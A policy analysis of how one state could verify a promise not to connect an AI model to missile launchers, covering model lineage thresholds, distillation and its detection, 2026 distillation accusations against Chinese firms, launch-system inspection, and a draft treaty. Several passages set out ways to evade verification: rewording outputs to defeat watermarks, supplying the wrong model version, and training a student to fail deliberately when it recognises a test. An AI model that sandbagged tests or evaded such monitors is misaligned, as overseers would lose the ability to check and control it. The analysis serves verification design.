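At 1%, M2 is far below the one-third threshold, so it would still count as M. It would count as M even above the threshold, which applies only to outsiders. When the original developer continues to work on a model, the Commission treats the result as the same model however much computing the work uses. A is M's developer, so it could not use the guidelines to argue that M2 is new.

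If the states applied the one-third threshold to A, A could escape its promise by training the model past the threshold, because the promise would not cover a "new" model. Companies in the EU have the opposite incentive, since crossing the threshold brings new duties. The further training between Llama 2 and Llemma, for example, used 37.5% as many tokens as the original training, and probably about 37.5% as much computing, since the models are the same size. Under a one-third rule for the whole chain, Llemma would count as a new model, even though its weights still contain overwhelming evidence of where they came from.

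Crossing the compute threshold would be expensive for A, but the extra training could also improve the model. Or A could use up the required compute without meaningfully changing M, by training in steps so small that the weights hardly moved. B would have trouble checking A's figures, because a weights file does not show how much compute went into it. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for a model's abilities, and its guidelines are not legally binding.

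A capability rule would compare what the two models can do. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest scoring each model on several broad abilities and adding up the differences:

$$\text{distance} = \sum_i |c_i - c'_i|$$

where $c_i$ is the original model's score on ability $i$ and $c'_i$ is the altered model's. Say that M scores 70, 65, 80 and 60 on four abilities, and M2 scores 69, 65, 78 and 60. (These numbers are invented.) The distance is 3, so if the states had set the limit at 10, M2 would still count as M.

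They could instead compare the two models' answers to individual questions. A fine-tuned M2 for decisions about whether to launch, so M2 might disagree with M on most questions about launching, and it would then count as new. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the broad scores for general-purpose models. They set no limit for either method, because they regard the choice of limit as a policy decision. A could also manipulate the broad scores by training M2 to fail at foreign languages and arithmetic. The distance might then rise to 50, even though M2 would still read radar tracks as well as before.

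Under either the compute rule or the capability rule, A can release a model from the promise by changing it enough, so B should insist on a lineage rule. A can fairly object that developers often build new models from old ones, so a promise about M could restrict A's models for decades, including some that have little to do with early warning.

One compromise would be to use the thresholds as the EU does, to add duties rather than remove them. The promise would cover all of M's descendants, and whenever one passed a compute or capability threshold, A would have to declare it and let B test it again. A would have to ask B before releasing a descendant from the promise. Regulators have not settled the details even for ordinary products. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, finds that deciding when changes should bring new obligations is particularly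 hard for general-purpose systems, because their intended purpose is less clear.

Neither a lineage rule nor the tests on weights would catch a student model that A trained from scratch on M's answers, because the student would start from its own random weights.

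## Distillation: passing on abilities without the weights

A student model can learn much of what M does without containing any of M's weights. State A needs only M's answers to train one, and M produces those every day at site S.

### How distillation works

Suppose State A wants a small, fast model for a computer at a missile base. Its engineers first choose the prompts, perhaps 40,000 radar recordings from site S plus simulated attacks, since the archive contains no real ones. They then run M on every prompt and save its answers, along with any reasoning it writes out.

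Next, they train the student to give the same answers. The student can start as a network with random weights or as an existing open model that already handles language. For each prompt, the training algorithm compares the student's answer with M's and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference. The engineers then test the student on recordings they kept out of training. If it does badly on decoys, they can ask M about more decoys and train the student again.

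Engineers who control the teacher can use its probabilities as well as its words. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, give a general formula for this. For each example, the training algorithm tries to reduce

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{hard}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{soft}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{hard}}$ measures how far the student is from the correct answer, $\ell_{\text{soft}}$ measures how far it is from the teacher's probabilities, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. If M gives a track a 70% chance of being a missile, 25% of being a satellite launcher and 5% of being an aircraft, the student learns from all three numbers. An outsider who sees only the word "missile" has less to work with.

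### What the student learns

Students pick up a teacher's habits of expression quickly. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) produced 24 students by distilling three teachers into four small open models, using each of two sets of mathematics prompts. In one of the small models, the teacher's influence was recognisable after 32 training examples. That is far too few to teach much mathematics, so a student can resemble its teacher without having learned anything useful. Five of the 24 students did no better than the models they started from.

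Other students score nearly as well as their teachers. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama on 40,000 passages from each of two teachers. The students scored 2.4 and 3.1 percentage points below their teachers on standard tests. But the Llama model was already a competent chatbot before this training, so the small gap doesn't show how much it learned from the passages.

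Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that abilities can spread beyond the subjects of the prompts. In Anthropic's own experiments, distilling a leading model could help a student with dangerous work in biology or hacking, even when the teacher's answers contained little about either. Anthropic gives no figures for this. It also says that the safeguards on its models do not transfer to the student, as one would expect of filters that run outside the weights. If site S had a filter to stop M from recommending a launch, a student at the missile base would not inherit it.

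A student is also likely to be weakest on cases missing from the prompts used to train it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. M might recognise such a reflection from its broad training, but a student trained only on ordinary tracks and simulated attacks might not. State B could therefore have more to fear if the student were linked to the launchers than if M were.

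### Outsiders and the accusations of 2026

An outsider has to get the teacher's answers through a service the owner controls. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it says Chinese companies have bought access through resellers that run large networks of false accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms.

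The numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Anthropic's September report gives higher figures, for partly different periods:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
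|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million, roughly twelve times the February total, though some of the increase may come from better detection. The report also accuses SenseTime of buying other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of setting up a reseller through a shell company to collect them.

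On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made similar accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They say DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted "billions of tokens" from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

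The US companies hold the records of this traffic, so the advisory may rest partly on the same evidence as Anthropic's reports. At least one detail in the advisory cannot be right as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek kept updating V3, so the agencies may have meant a later version.

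The Chinese government rejects the accusations. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a story in the state-run Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. The ministry also said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused Washington of a double standard. Anthropic and the US agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to false accounts and broken terms of use, which the ministry's point about common practice does not address.

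In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, the Global Times' story on the June accusation, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment when the story ran.

Even if every figure is correct, the totals measure how much the companies used Claude and are weak evidence of how much their models improved. Some of the exchanges were probably never used for training. Anthropic says Zhipu used Claude largely to clean up text it had already collected, and that Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges. To measure the gain, someone would have to train the same student model with and without Claude's answers and compare the two. Anthropic reports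 a "significant uplift" from distillation in its own research but gives no such comparison for any of the accused companies' models. It also has a commercial interest in the subject and used the February accusations to argue for chip export controls.

The forwarding also matters for promises about connections. Anthropic thinks one of Moonshot's customers probably worked with the Chinese military. That customer asked what seemed to be Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse camera footage of a particular person, and by Anthropic's account the request went to Claude. A model can therefore do military work that its owner forbids, without the owner or the user knowing.

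### When the promiser distils its own model

State A would face none of these obstacles. It owns M, so it needs no false accounts and can save M's full reasoning and probabilities. Outsiders have to work much harder to get a model's reasoning. Anthropic says one company tried more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different trick, to find out which would get Claude to reveal its reasoning.

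Leading AI companies also routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's February post. Engineers in State A might distill M for a missile base because the base asked for a faster model, without thinking of it as a way round a promise. If B complained, A could truthfully reply that M itself had never been connected to the launchers.

The student could be much easier to hide than M. At 16 bits per weight, M's one-terabyte file holds about 500 billion weights. A student with 8 billion weights, like the ones te Lintelo and colleagues trained, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a single H100 chip. It might be too small to read radar tracks as well as M, although it would only have to learn that one task.

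Guarding M's weights would not prevent any of this. Even a monitored data centre has to send out M's answers, and A can train a student on them. Rinberg and colleagues' leak detector would not help, because it looks for answers that an honest copy of M would have been unlikely to give, and a student can learn from M's ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues' proposed traffic recorder would make A's work easier, because A would have to keep a complete set of prompts and answers. If M assessed one track every ten seconds, A would have 40,000 examples in less than five days.

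B's monitors could check the requests for the warning signs Anthropic uses, which are a huge volume of requests, very repetitive wording and a focus on a few abilities. But site S's normal work has all of these, because M answers thousands of nearly identical questions about radar tracks every day. A large batch of simulated attacks might look odd, though A could say it was for training the duty officers.

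### Looking for the teacher in the student's answers

If State B suspected that a model at the missile base was M's student, the tests on weights would help little. Thakur and Khoury class a student that inherited none of its teacher's weights as unrelated, even if it imitates the teacher's outputs perfectly. If A had built the student from an open model, the tests would identify that model and miss M.

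Rawat and colleagues look for the teacher's influence by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from several possible teachers and measure how well each version of the student predicts them. For an answer $y$, let $\ell(y)$ be a model's average surprise per token, which is lower when the model gave the actual tokens a higher probability. A teacher's score is the average, over all its answers, of

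$$\ell_{\text{old}}(y) - \ell_{\text{new}}(y)$$

A high score means the student has become much better at predicting that teacher's answers. The candidate with the highest score is the most likely teacher.

The test needs the comparison with the old version because otherwise it tends to pick whichever teacher writes the most predictable text. With the comparison included, it picked the right teacher out of four for all 19 students that had improved through distillation. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for all seven public models that DeepSeek-R1's answers had helped to train.

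B's problem is harder, because the true teacher may not be among the candidates, or there may be no teacher at all. Rawat and colleagues therefore report a teacher only if its lead over the runner-up passes a threshold. When they set the threshold using other students of the same teachers, the test detected 13 of the 19 students with no false alarms. But it detected only one of the seven that had learned from a Llama model, whose influence was faint. When they set the threshold without any students of the true teacher, and then removed that teacher from the candidates, the test wrongly named another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. To set a threshold for M, B would probably need A to train some practice students of M.

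A would also have to supply M's reasoning, the suspect model's token probabilities and a genuine earlier version of the suspect. When the team used DeepSeek-R1's final answers without its reasoning, the test never identified it as the teacher. If A trained the student from random weights on M's answers alone, there might be no useful earlier version. An untrained network predicts almost all text equally poorly, so comparing the student with one would add nothing to the student's raw predictions, which the team found unreliable.

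Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, describe a method that needs only written answers. It replaces each word with its part of speech, so that "a fast missile" becomes article, adjective, noun, and counts sequences of three to five of these. From the counts it builds a profile of each possible teacher and measures how far the student's answers are from each profile. Some teachers write in a way that resembles everyone else's, so the method adjusts for this:

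$$Z = \frac{\text{student's average distance} - \text{other teachers' average distance}}{\text{spread of the other teachers' distances}}$$

The teacher with the lowest $Z$ is the likeliest source, and the method names nobody if the lead is too small.

This worked well even on students that had been trained further since the distillation. The team tested twelve public models that other groups had made from two students of DeepSeek-R1, and traced all twelve back to it with both mathematics and conversation prompts. On mathematics, the older method also traced all twelve when the team gave it the right earlier version, but only three when they gave it a version from after the distillation. A could exploit this by giving B the wrong version.

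Jang and colleagues also tested their method on two groups of 19 new students. It detected 18 of the 19 that had learned from mathematics answers and 15 of the 19 that had learned from conversations. It identified no teacher when the team removed the true one from the list. It performs much worse when the list includes close relatives of the teacher, which could be a problem if A has trained several models on similar data. Further training can also hide the source completely, so the team warns that a negative result does not prove the student never used the teacher's answers. They have not yet tested the method against someone trying to evade it.

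A third approach, which te Lintelo and colleagues applied to mixture-of-experts models, is to mark the teacher in advance. These models contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The owner chooses a secret list of tokens and trains a few secretly chosen experts to make those tokens slightly more likely. To check a text, the owner runs it through the marked model to find where those experts would have been used, then tests whether the listed tokens appear unusually often at those positions.

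The students learned this preference from the text alone. The test flagged 79.2% of the texts from one student and 81.1% from the other, compared with 1.4% and 1.3% for control students that had learned from unmarked versions of the same teachers. B could be much more certain by testing several texts. If it tested twenty and counted five or more flags as a positive result, a model that had not learned from marked text would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of testing positive, as long as the flags were independent.

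The mark has to be in M before A collects the answers, and A must not have an unmarked copy. A has already trained M, so it could mark one copy to satisfy B and distill the unmarked original. A successor to M could avoid this problem if a neutral organisation added the mark in a monitored data centre and kept the list secret. Even then, A could have another model reword the answers before training the student. The team did not test this on training data, but rewording the marked models' own texts cut detection to 34.9% for one model and 57.0% for the other.

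The last two methods also need a fair amount of text. Te Lintelo and colleagues detected only about half of 100-token passages, even when the marked models themselves had written them. A model at a missile base might produce only a number or the word "hostile", with no grammar or word choice to examine. Shi and colleagues have a method for image classifiers, which may be closer to what B would find at such a base, but it requires the student's weights.

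### Defining a student in the promise

To cover students, a model-level promise would have to say

$$\forall d\,\bigl((R(d) \lor Q(d)) \rightarrow \neg F(d)\bigr)$$

where $Q(d)$ means "deployment $d$ runs a student of M". The two states would then have to agree on what a student is.

Defining a student as any model trained on M's outputs would cover far too much. M's reports would end up in A's military archives, and if A used those archives to train a translation program, the program would count as a student because of a few of M's sentences. The states could set a minimum share of training data that must come from M, but a tiny share can be enough for useful distillation. The 40,000 passages in the experiment by te Lintelo and colleagues came to about 20 million tokens. That is 0.0002% of the data for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, so a limit of 0.1% would allow almost 500 times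 as much.

The same definition could also cover too little. M could grade another model's answers as right or wrong, and A could train the student on those grades without using any sentence M wrote. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader in this way. The states would have to count grades as outputs. They would also have to cover students of students. Otherwise, A could train one model on M's answers and use that model to teach the next. B could check any of this only from A's training records, and A could omit things from them.

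A definition based on measured abilities avoids the need for those records. The promise could cover any model that reads radar tracks at least 90% as accurately as M. It would then apply to models unrelated to M, including foreign and open ones, and A might object that its promise was about M, not radar analysis in general. B might welcome the wider coverage, but it should worry about models below the threshold. A could still let a student that was only 80% as accurate as M run the launchers, although that student would be more likely to raise a false alarm. A could also train a student to do badly whenever it recognised the test.

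The third option is to define students by who made them and when. Because A can distill M whenever it likes, any model that A trains or updates after M exists could be a student. The promise could treat every such model as a student unless A shows otherwise, for example with records from a data centre that B had monitored since the start of training. B would no longer have to prove what A used as training data.

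This would cover many models with no connection to M, such as a chatbot for A's hospitals. But the promise only forbids links to missile launch systems, which a hospital chatbot does not need, so the extra coverage would burden A very little. The burden would be greater if the promise also forbade links to ordinary military networks.

An origin rule would still not cover a student model that a foreign contractor or an ally trained for A, unless the states extended the rule to models that A buys or borrows. It would also not cover an open model whose developers had distilled M through a public service, if M had one. If the states closed these gaps too, the promise would cover almost any recent model that A might connect to its launchers, and naming M would do little more than set the date from which the rule applied.

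## Checking the weapon or control system instead of the model

If State A's promise covers almost any model it might connect to its launchers, A has little need to name M and could promise instead that its launch system takes no orders from any AI. This receiving-system commitment is a serious alternative to tracking models, because State B fears a launch, and M cannot launch anything without a launcher. If only a person can fire A's missiles, B does not need to know how many copies of M exist, how A has altered them or what models trained on their outputs have learned.

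Let $I$ be the set of inputs that can carry an order to the launch system, and write $H(i)$ for "input $i$ carries orders only from people". The promise is then

$$\forall i \in I,\ H(i)$$

Unlike a model's deployments, the inputs in $I$ all lead to machines at known locations, so inspectors could in principle check every one.

This changes how far a clean inspection should reassure B. A secret link to the launchers has to end at a launcher, so if B inspects them all, any cheating would almost certainly involve an inspected site. If very good inspectors then found nothing, B's suspicion would fall from 30% to about 2%, as in the best case at site S. But launch systems are among the most secret machines a state owns. If A hid so much that the inspectors caught only half of violations, a clean inspection would lower B's suspicion only to about 18%.

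### Which parts of a launch system to inspect

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a Georgetown University paper with the same title as Harack's, proposes a way to limit what inspectors see. A weapon's owner opens only the subsystems that matter to the promise, which Mittelsteadt calls verification zones. The other subsystems, called quarantine zones, stay closed, and inspectors assume that they contain AI. To check that a drone cannot fire without a human, for example, inspectors would examine the part that releases weapons and ignore the fuel system.

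A small piece of software, called a checkpoint, sits between the zones and passes only approved instructions from approved sources. Inspectors read its code and trace each instruction back to its source. If a command to fire could come from a quarantine zone, they have to assume that an AI could send it. The owner can instead have no wire between the zones, which is simpler to check.

A simplified launch system for State A might have four inputs:

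| Input | What it carries | What inspectors would check | What A could keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order receiver | Launch orders from high command | Orders go to the crew's screen and no further | Codes and message formats |
| Crew's switches | The crew's decision to fire | Nothing else can close the firing circuit | Who is on duty and when |
| Target loader | Coordinates | It cannot pass on a command to fire | The targets |
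| Maintenance port | Fault reports and software updates | Updates cannot reach the firing circuit | The missile's faults |

The wording of the promise matters for the target loader. Mittelsteadt describes a "centaur checkpoint", which would let an AI send coordinates but block it from firing. That would satisfy a promise that the launchers take no *orders* from AI, but M could still change where the missiles went after a crew had decided to fire them. A promise that the launchers take no *input* from AI would rule this out, but A would have to show where its coordinates came from, and coordinates are among the things it would be least willing to discuss with B.

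Inspectors could also look for AI chips. If the firing subsystem has none and no wire leads to it from elsewhere, an AI probably does not control it. Mittelsteadt considers this an initial check, because ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly. This check alone would be especially weak at a launcher, since M could run hundreds of miles away and send a single short command.

Software can change as soon as the inspectors leave. Mittelsteadt suggests they keep a hash of the inspected code and compare it on later visits, or fit a device that regularly hashes the code and broadcasts the result. Another option is a sensor that picks up the faint radio emissions of a working computer and raises an alarm when the pattern changes. Mittelsteadt cites research in which a similar method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time, but warns that ageing chips and nearby radar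 could disturb the readings. A might also refuse to put a rival's listening device next to a computer that handles launch codes.

The openness also puts A's nuclear deterrent at risk. If B's experts read the checkpoint's code and found a flaw, B might be able to stop A's missiles from firing at all.

Existing weapons may not divide neatly into zones either. Mittelsteadt expects owners to make the changes gradually, as they build new systems. The Sentinel, which the United States is developing to replace its Minuteman missiles, would be a natural place to start, but nobody is negotiating such a requirement for it.

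### What the human step has to show

Checking that a switch exists is not enough if a machine can press it. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) set out what a human decision to use a remotely operated weapon should involve. They criticise a Pentagon directive that relied on a human to "select" targets without making clear whether the operator had to mark a target on the screen or could just say "Go". They would require an unmistakable action to choose the target whenever there was any ambiguity, and another to fire. Each attack would also need a named operator and a commander accountable for it, perhaps identified by codes in physical keys they carried.

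B would also want the crew's action at State A's launchers to come after the order and expire quickly. If an officer could turn a key at the start of a shift and leave it turned, any later signal might launch the missiles. A password would be little better, because software could type it. A switch that physically breaks the firing circuit unless two people hold it closed would be easier to inspect, and it has no code for B to attack.

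Gubrud and Altmann also designed a way to check afterwards that a human had ordered an attack. The operator's console saves what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. A sealed device, which they call a "glass box" because its design is public, stores a hash of this record and the time. The console sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which records when the weapon fired. If the order's recorded time is earlier than the firing time, and the weapon's box holds the matching hash, the weapon was in contact with that console.

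The state keeps the records, and international inspectors collect only the hashes. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that the inspectors could ask for some of the original records months later, when they no longer matter to the fighting, and check them against the hashes. The inspectors could choose attacks at random or pick suspicious ones, where the weapon reacted too fast for a human.

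The hash does not show that a record was genuine to begin with. In 2013, people could reasonably treat a video of someone's hands as good evidence. But a state with current AI might be able to generate one and feed it to the box, so inspectors would also have to check the camera and its wiring.

The scheme also suits weapons that fire often. After a nuclear launch, the record would be of little use to B. B could instead ask for records of drills and test launches to see whether each began with the crew's action, though A would know that B would read them.

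### Limits on types and limits on single weapons

Arms control negotiators have long had to deal with machines that look alike but do different jobs. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II, mostly limited types of weapon, because the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites and other means of observing each other from a distance. If either side tested one launcher with an intercontinental missile, every launcher of that type counted as an intercontinental missile launcher. Likewise, once an unmanned aircraft had carried a weapon in a test, all aircraft of its type counted as weapons unless visible design features set the unarmed ones apart.

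Under SALT II, an aircraft could be exempt from the limit on its type if it had "functionally related observable differences", visible features showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. Cosmetic changes such as new paint did not count. The Soviet Union agreed to give such features to 31 tankers of a bomber type. The differences distinguished heavy bombers from other aircraft, and carriers of long-range cruise missiles from other bombers, but not nuclear aircraft from non-nuclear ones. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified the treaty, but both honoured it until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

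The INF Treaty of 1987 went further and banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or not. Once the two countries had destroyed their stocks, a single such missile anywhere was a violation, so nobody had to count missiles against a permitted number. The two countries still had to agree on which missiles the ban covered. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a missile whose range exceeded the 500-kilometre lower limit, which Russia denied.

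New START, which took effect in 2011, relied much more on checking individual weapons than the earlier START treaty, which had assumed that every missile of a given type carried the same number of warheads. Under New START the two sides counted the warheads actually on each missile, as the US government explained to the Senate in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, a number that its owner could not change or reuse. If a missile sat in a closed canister, the owner had to repeat the number on the outside. Inspectors could then compare the weapons at a base with the list of identifiers.

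State A's promise could take either form. If the two states banned all AI from the launch system, inspectors who found an AI chip there would not have to work out what it did. If they allowed AI for maintenance but not for firing, A could keep a useful tool, but B would have to examine each launcher and its wiring separately.

### How weapons resemble software

Some weapons, like software, have important features that can't be seen from outside. The foreword to Huisken's study of SALT II notes that nobody could reliably tell a cruise missile's range or warhead from its appearance, its test flights or the aircraft that carried it. This made cruise missiles one of the most contentious subjects in the talks.

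The B-52 bomber is an even closer parallel. To stay within New START's limits, the US Air Force made 30 of its 76 B-52Hs non-nuclear. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* quotes a 2018 Russian letter that describes the work. Technicians removed a switch and a connection box, fitted a plate to block the switch, took out some cable connectors and capped the wires. Russia complained that the Air Force could easily reverse these changes.

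New START expired in February 2026, and the Air Force now says it can make the whole fleet nuclear-capable if the president orders it. People disagree about how hard that would be. According to TWZ, a former B-52 pilot thought the wiring was probably still in place, while a senior Democrat in Congress said the work would be expensive. A might only need to reconnect a cable at a launcher.

New START released a bomber type from its limits once no bombers of that type were equipped for nuclear weapons. The United States used this rule for the B-1B. Only some B-52Hs remained equipped for nuclear weapons, so the treaty required differences between them and the others that satellites or inspectors could see. Acton and Vaddi, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, expected the same dispute over telling bombers apart to arise with newer types, because Russia and the United States might equip only some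 of each type for nuclear weapons.

In other ways, missiles are much easier to track than models. A new missile came under New START's limits when it left the factory, and for solid-fuelled missiles the owner had to give 48 hours' notice so that the other side's satellites could watch. Copying M would take about 13 minutes, far less time than building a missile. A duplicate missile number would also be evidence of cheating, whereas a duplicate hash would not, because all copies of M have the same hash even when A is honest.

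If a state promises not to connect an AI model to its weapon or control systems, a rival can count launchers instead of model files. The United States, for instance, has 400 Minuteman missiles in silos, few enough to list and visit. The rival would need to visit nearly all of them, or the control centres they share, because a random sample could easily miss a single forbidden link to a model.

In a political crisis, B could also keep counting launchers more easily than it could check the rest of the promise. The US State Department (2025) reports that the United States stopped giving Russia its New START data in March 2023, and its notifications that June, in response to Russian violations. The Deep Cuts Commission (2023), a group of arms control experts, judged that each side could still count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers from a distance with fairly high confidence, but would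 become less confident over time about the warheads on them. A cable inside a launch centre is even harder to see from space, so if A expelled the inspectors, B would know how many launchers A had but not what could fire them.

### Cheap weapons with changeable software

Inspecting the weapon works much less well for drones. Suppose A has 100,000 drones and has secretly installed software on 1% of them that lets them attack without a human. Inspectors who examined 300 drones at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one with the software ($1 - 0.99^{300}$), so the number of drones alone would not prevent detection. But A could wait until the inspectors left and then install the software on all 100,000.

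Altmann considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone cannot attack by itself. Even if a government let inspectors read the drone's software, the government could install a different version soon afterwards. A launcher's firing circuit can include a switch that has to be closed by hand. But a remotely controlled drone has to fire on an electronic signal, and an onboard computer can produce the same signal.

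The glass boxes were meant to solve this, and they could work where drones have a good link to their operators. For drones that destroy themselves in the attack, Altmann proposes sending the data back just before they strike. But autonomous drones are most useful when an enemy is jamming the radio, and then they cannot send their records. Inspectors may find it hard to tell a lost record from one that never existed.

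A drone that A never registered would have no glass box. Gubrud and Altmann also propose routine inspections of the places where states develop, test, make and store such weapons, in a 2014 follow-up, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* They think a programme large enough to threaten another country would be hard to hide. This argument is more convincing for a new class of large aircraft than for a software update to drones A already owns.

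Applying SALT II's rule about types to drones would make it unnecessary to read their software. If one drone of a type ever attacked without a human, every drone of that type would count as autonomous. But almost any armed drone with a camera and a decent computer might qualify, and Altmann says about 40 countries have armed drones and will not give them up soon. In 2024 he thought states could still agree on a ban before they deployed weapons that search an area and choose their own targets, but that the opportunity might close within a few years. Fully autonomous drones are now in use, so it has probably closed.

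Lamberth and Scharre (2023) reach a similar view about military AI in general. They call a total ban unworkable but think states could prohibit some uses if they defined them clearly and could verify compliance. Using AI to launch nuclear missiles is a better candidate for prohibition than using it to fly drones, because missile launchers are few, expensive and fixed.

### Channels that lead everywhere

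Some dangers have no launcher to inspect. If B feared that M would break into B's power grid over the internet, the system receiving M's messages would be the grid itself. A could promise to keep M away from the grid, but M would need only an ordinary internet connection to reach it, and inspectors could not tell from that connection where M's next message would go. B would do better to secure the grid, or to go back to checking what M can connect to.

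General networks can also undermine the promise about launchers. A missile crew acts on messages from high command. If an AI broke into the network that carries those messages and sent a convincing order, the crew would turn their keys, even though every input at the launcher worked as A had promised. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a related warning from a group of American and Chinese experts that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

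Inspectors would therefore need to trace the order back from the launcher, through the relay stations, to the person who gave it. The further they went, the more of A's command system they would see. A might accept inspectors in one launch centre but still refuse to show them how its leaders would send orders in a war.

### Advice that reaches the launch decision

M can also influence a launch without sending any orders. If an officer at site S passes M's warning to the president, the president orders a launch, and the crew obeys, then the launch system has taken no orders from an AI. The US-China statement on human control, discussed earlier, does not rule this out either.

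How much the human step helps depends on how often people reject a false warning. Let $f$ be the chance that M gives a false warning of attack in a given year, and $a$ the chance that people approve a launch when it does. The yearly chance of an accidental launch from this cause is then

$$f \times a$$

With a direct link from M to the launchers, $a$ is 1. As an invented example, suppose that $f$ is 1%. If the people in the chain would approve 95% of false warnings, the chance of an accidental launch is 0.95% a year, compared with 1% for a direct link. If they would approve only 5%, it is 0.05%. Inspectors would find the same switches at the launcher in both cases.

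Gubrud and Altmann saw this problem and proposed a strict requirement that a commander have enough information to judge a target without relying on a machine's assessment, or even on a machine's processing of the raw data. This may be practical for a drone operator watching video, but it is unworkable for early warning, since nobody can look at raw radar signals and see a missile thousands of kilometres away.

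Armed forces are also relying on AI more. In his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March that AI is "now integral" to the command's mission, including interpreting large amounts of data. Kimball fears that faster processing will weaken human oversight of decisions and the plans behind them. He gives no measurements of this effect, but the concern is reasonable when a president may have only minutes to respond.

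Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow AI that launches weapons by itself, though they have not formally renounced it. It expects AI's military effects to come from organisations changing their training and routines around it. If so, B would learn more from how A's officers use M than from how the launchers are wired.

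In the 1983 false alarm, the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov judged the warning false partly because it showed only five missiles, far fewer than he expected in a real attack. A could try to preserve that kind of judgement by requiring confirmation from a second warning system that uses no AI. B could inspect the second system, and A could run drills with false warnings and tell B how often its officers rejected them. But officers may be more sceptical in a drill than in a crisis, and A could coach them. An officer might also hear M's assessment by telephone from site S before checking the second system, and read its screen with that assessment in mind.

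## Commitments that cover every use of a model

A promise about the launchers would not protect State B if M broke into State B's power grid or sent a forged order through State A's command network. To cover these dangers, State A would have to make a promise about M itself that applies wherever M runs.

### A draft for M

A hypothetical text might have seven clauses and deal only with launch systems, but the two states could add power grids or command networks to clause 4.

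1. "M" means the weights that experts from both states tested and hashed together on 1 January, every copy of them, and any file from which someone could recover them.
2. The promise also covers every model whose weights descend from M's, however much State A has trained, merged or compressed it. Only State B can release a descendant.
3. It covers any other model that State A has trained, updated, bought or borrowed since it finished training M, unless monitored training records show that the model learned nothing from M's outputs.
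4. No covered model may send orders, target coordinates or anything else to a missile launch system by a route that software can complete on its own. Covered models may advise people.
5. State A declares every site that stores or runs M or a descendant, the number of chips there, the purpose, and the systems that receive the output. It declares a new site 48 hours before copying the weights to it. It also declares any other covered model on a military network.
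6. A joint commission may inspect the declared sites, the launch systems and all large data centres in State A, and may interview their staff. Neutral engineers run any test that needs A's secrets.
7. An undeclared copy is a breach even if it has no connection to anything. When B suspects a breach, A has 24 hours to explain, and then the commission investigates. B may put its forces back on higher alert at any time.

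Clause 1 covers encrypted and reformatted files, which have different hashes from the original. Clause 3 is the origin rule for student models. Clause 3 also covers A's hospital chatbots, so clause 5 requires A to declare such models only if they run on a military network.

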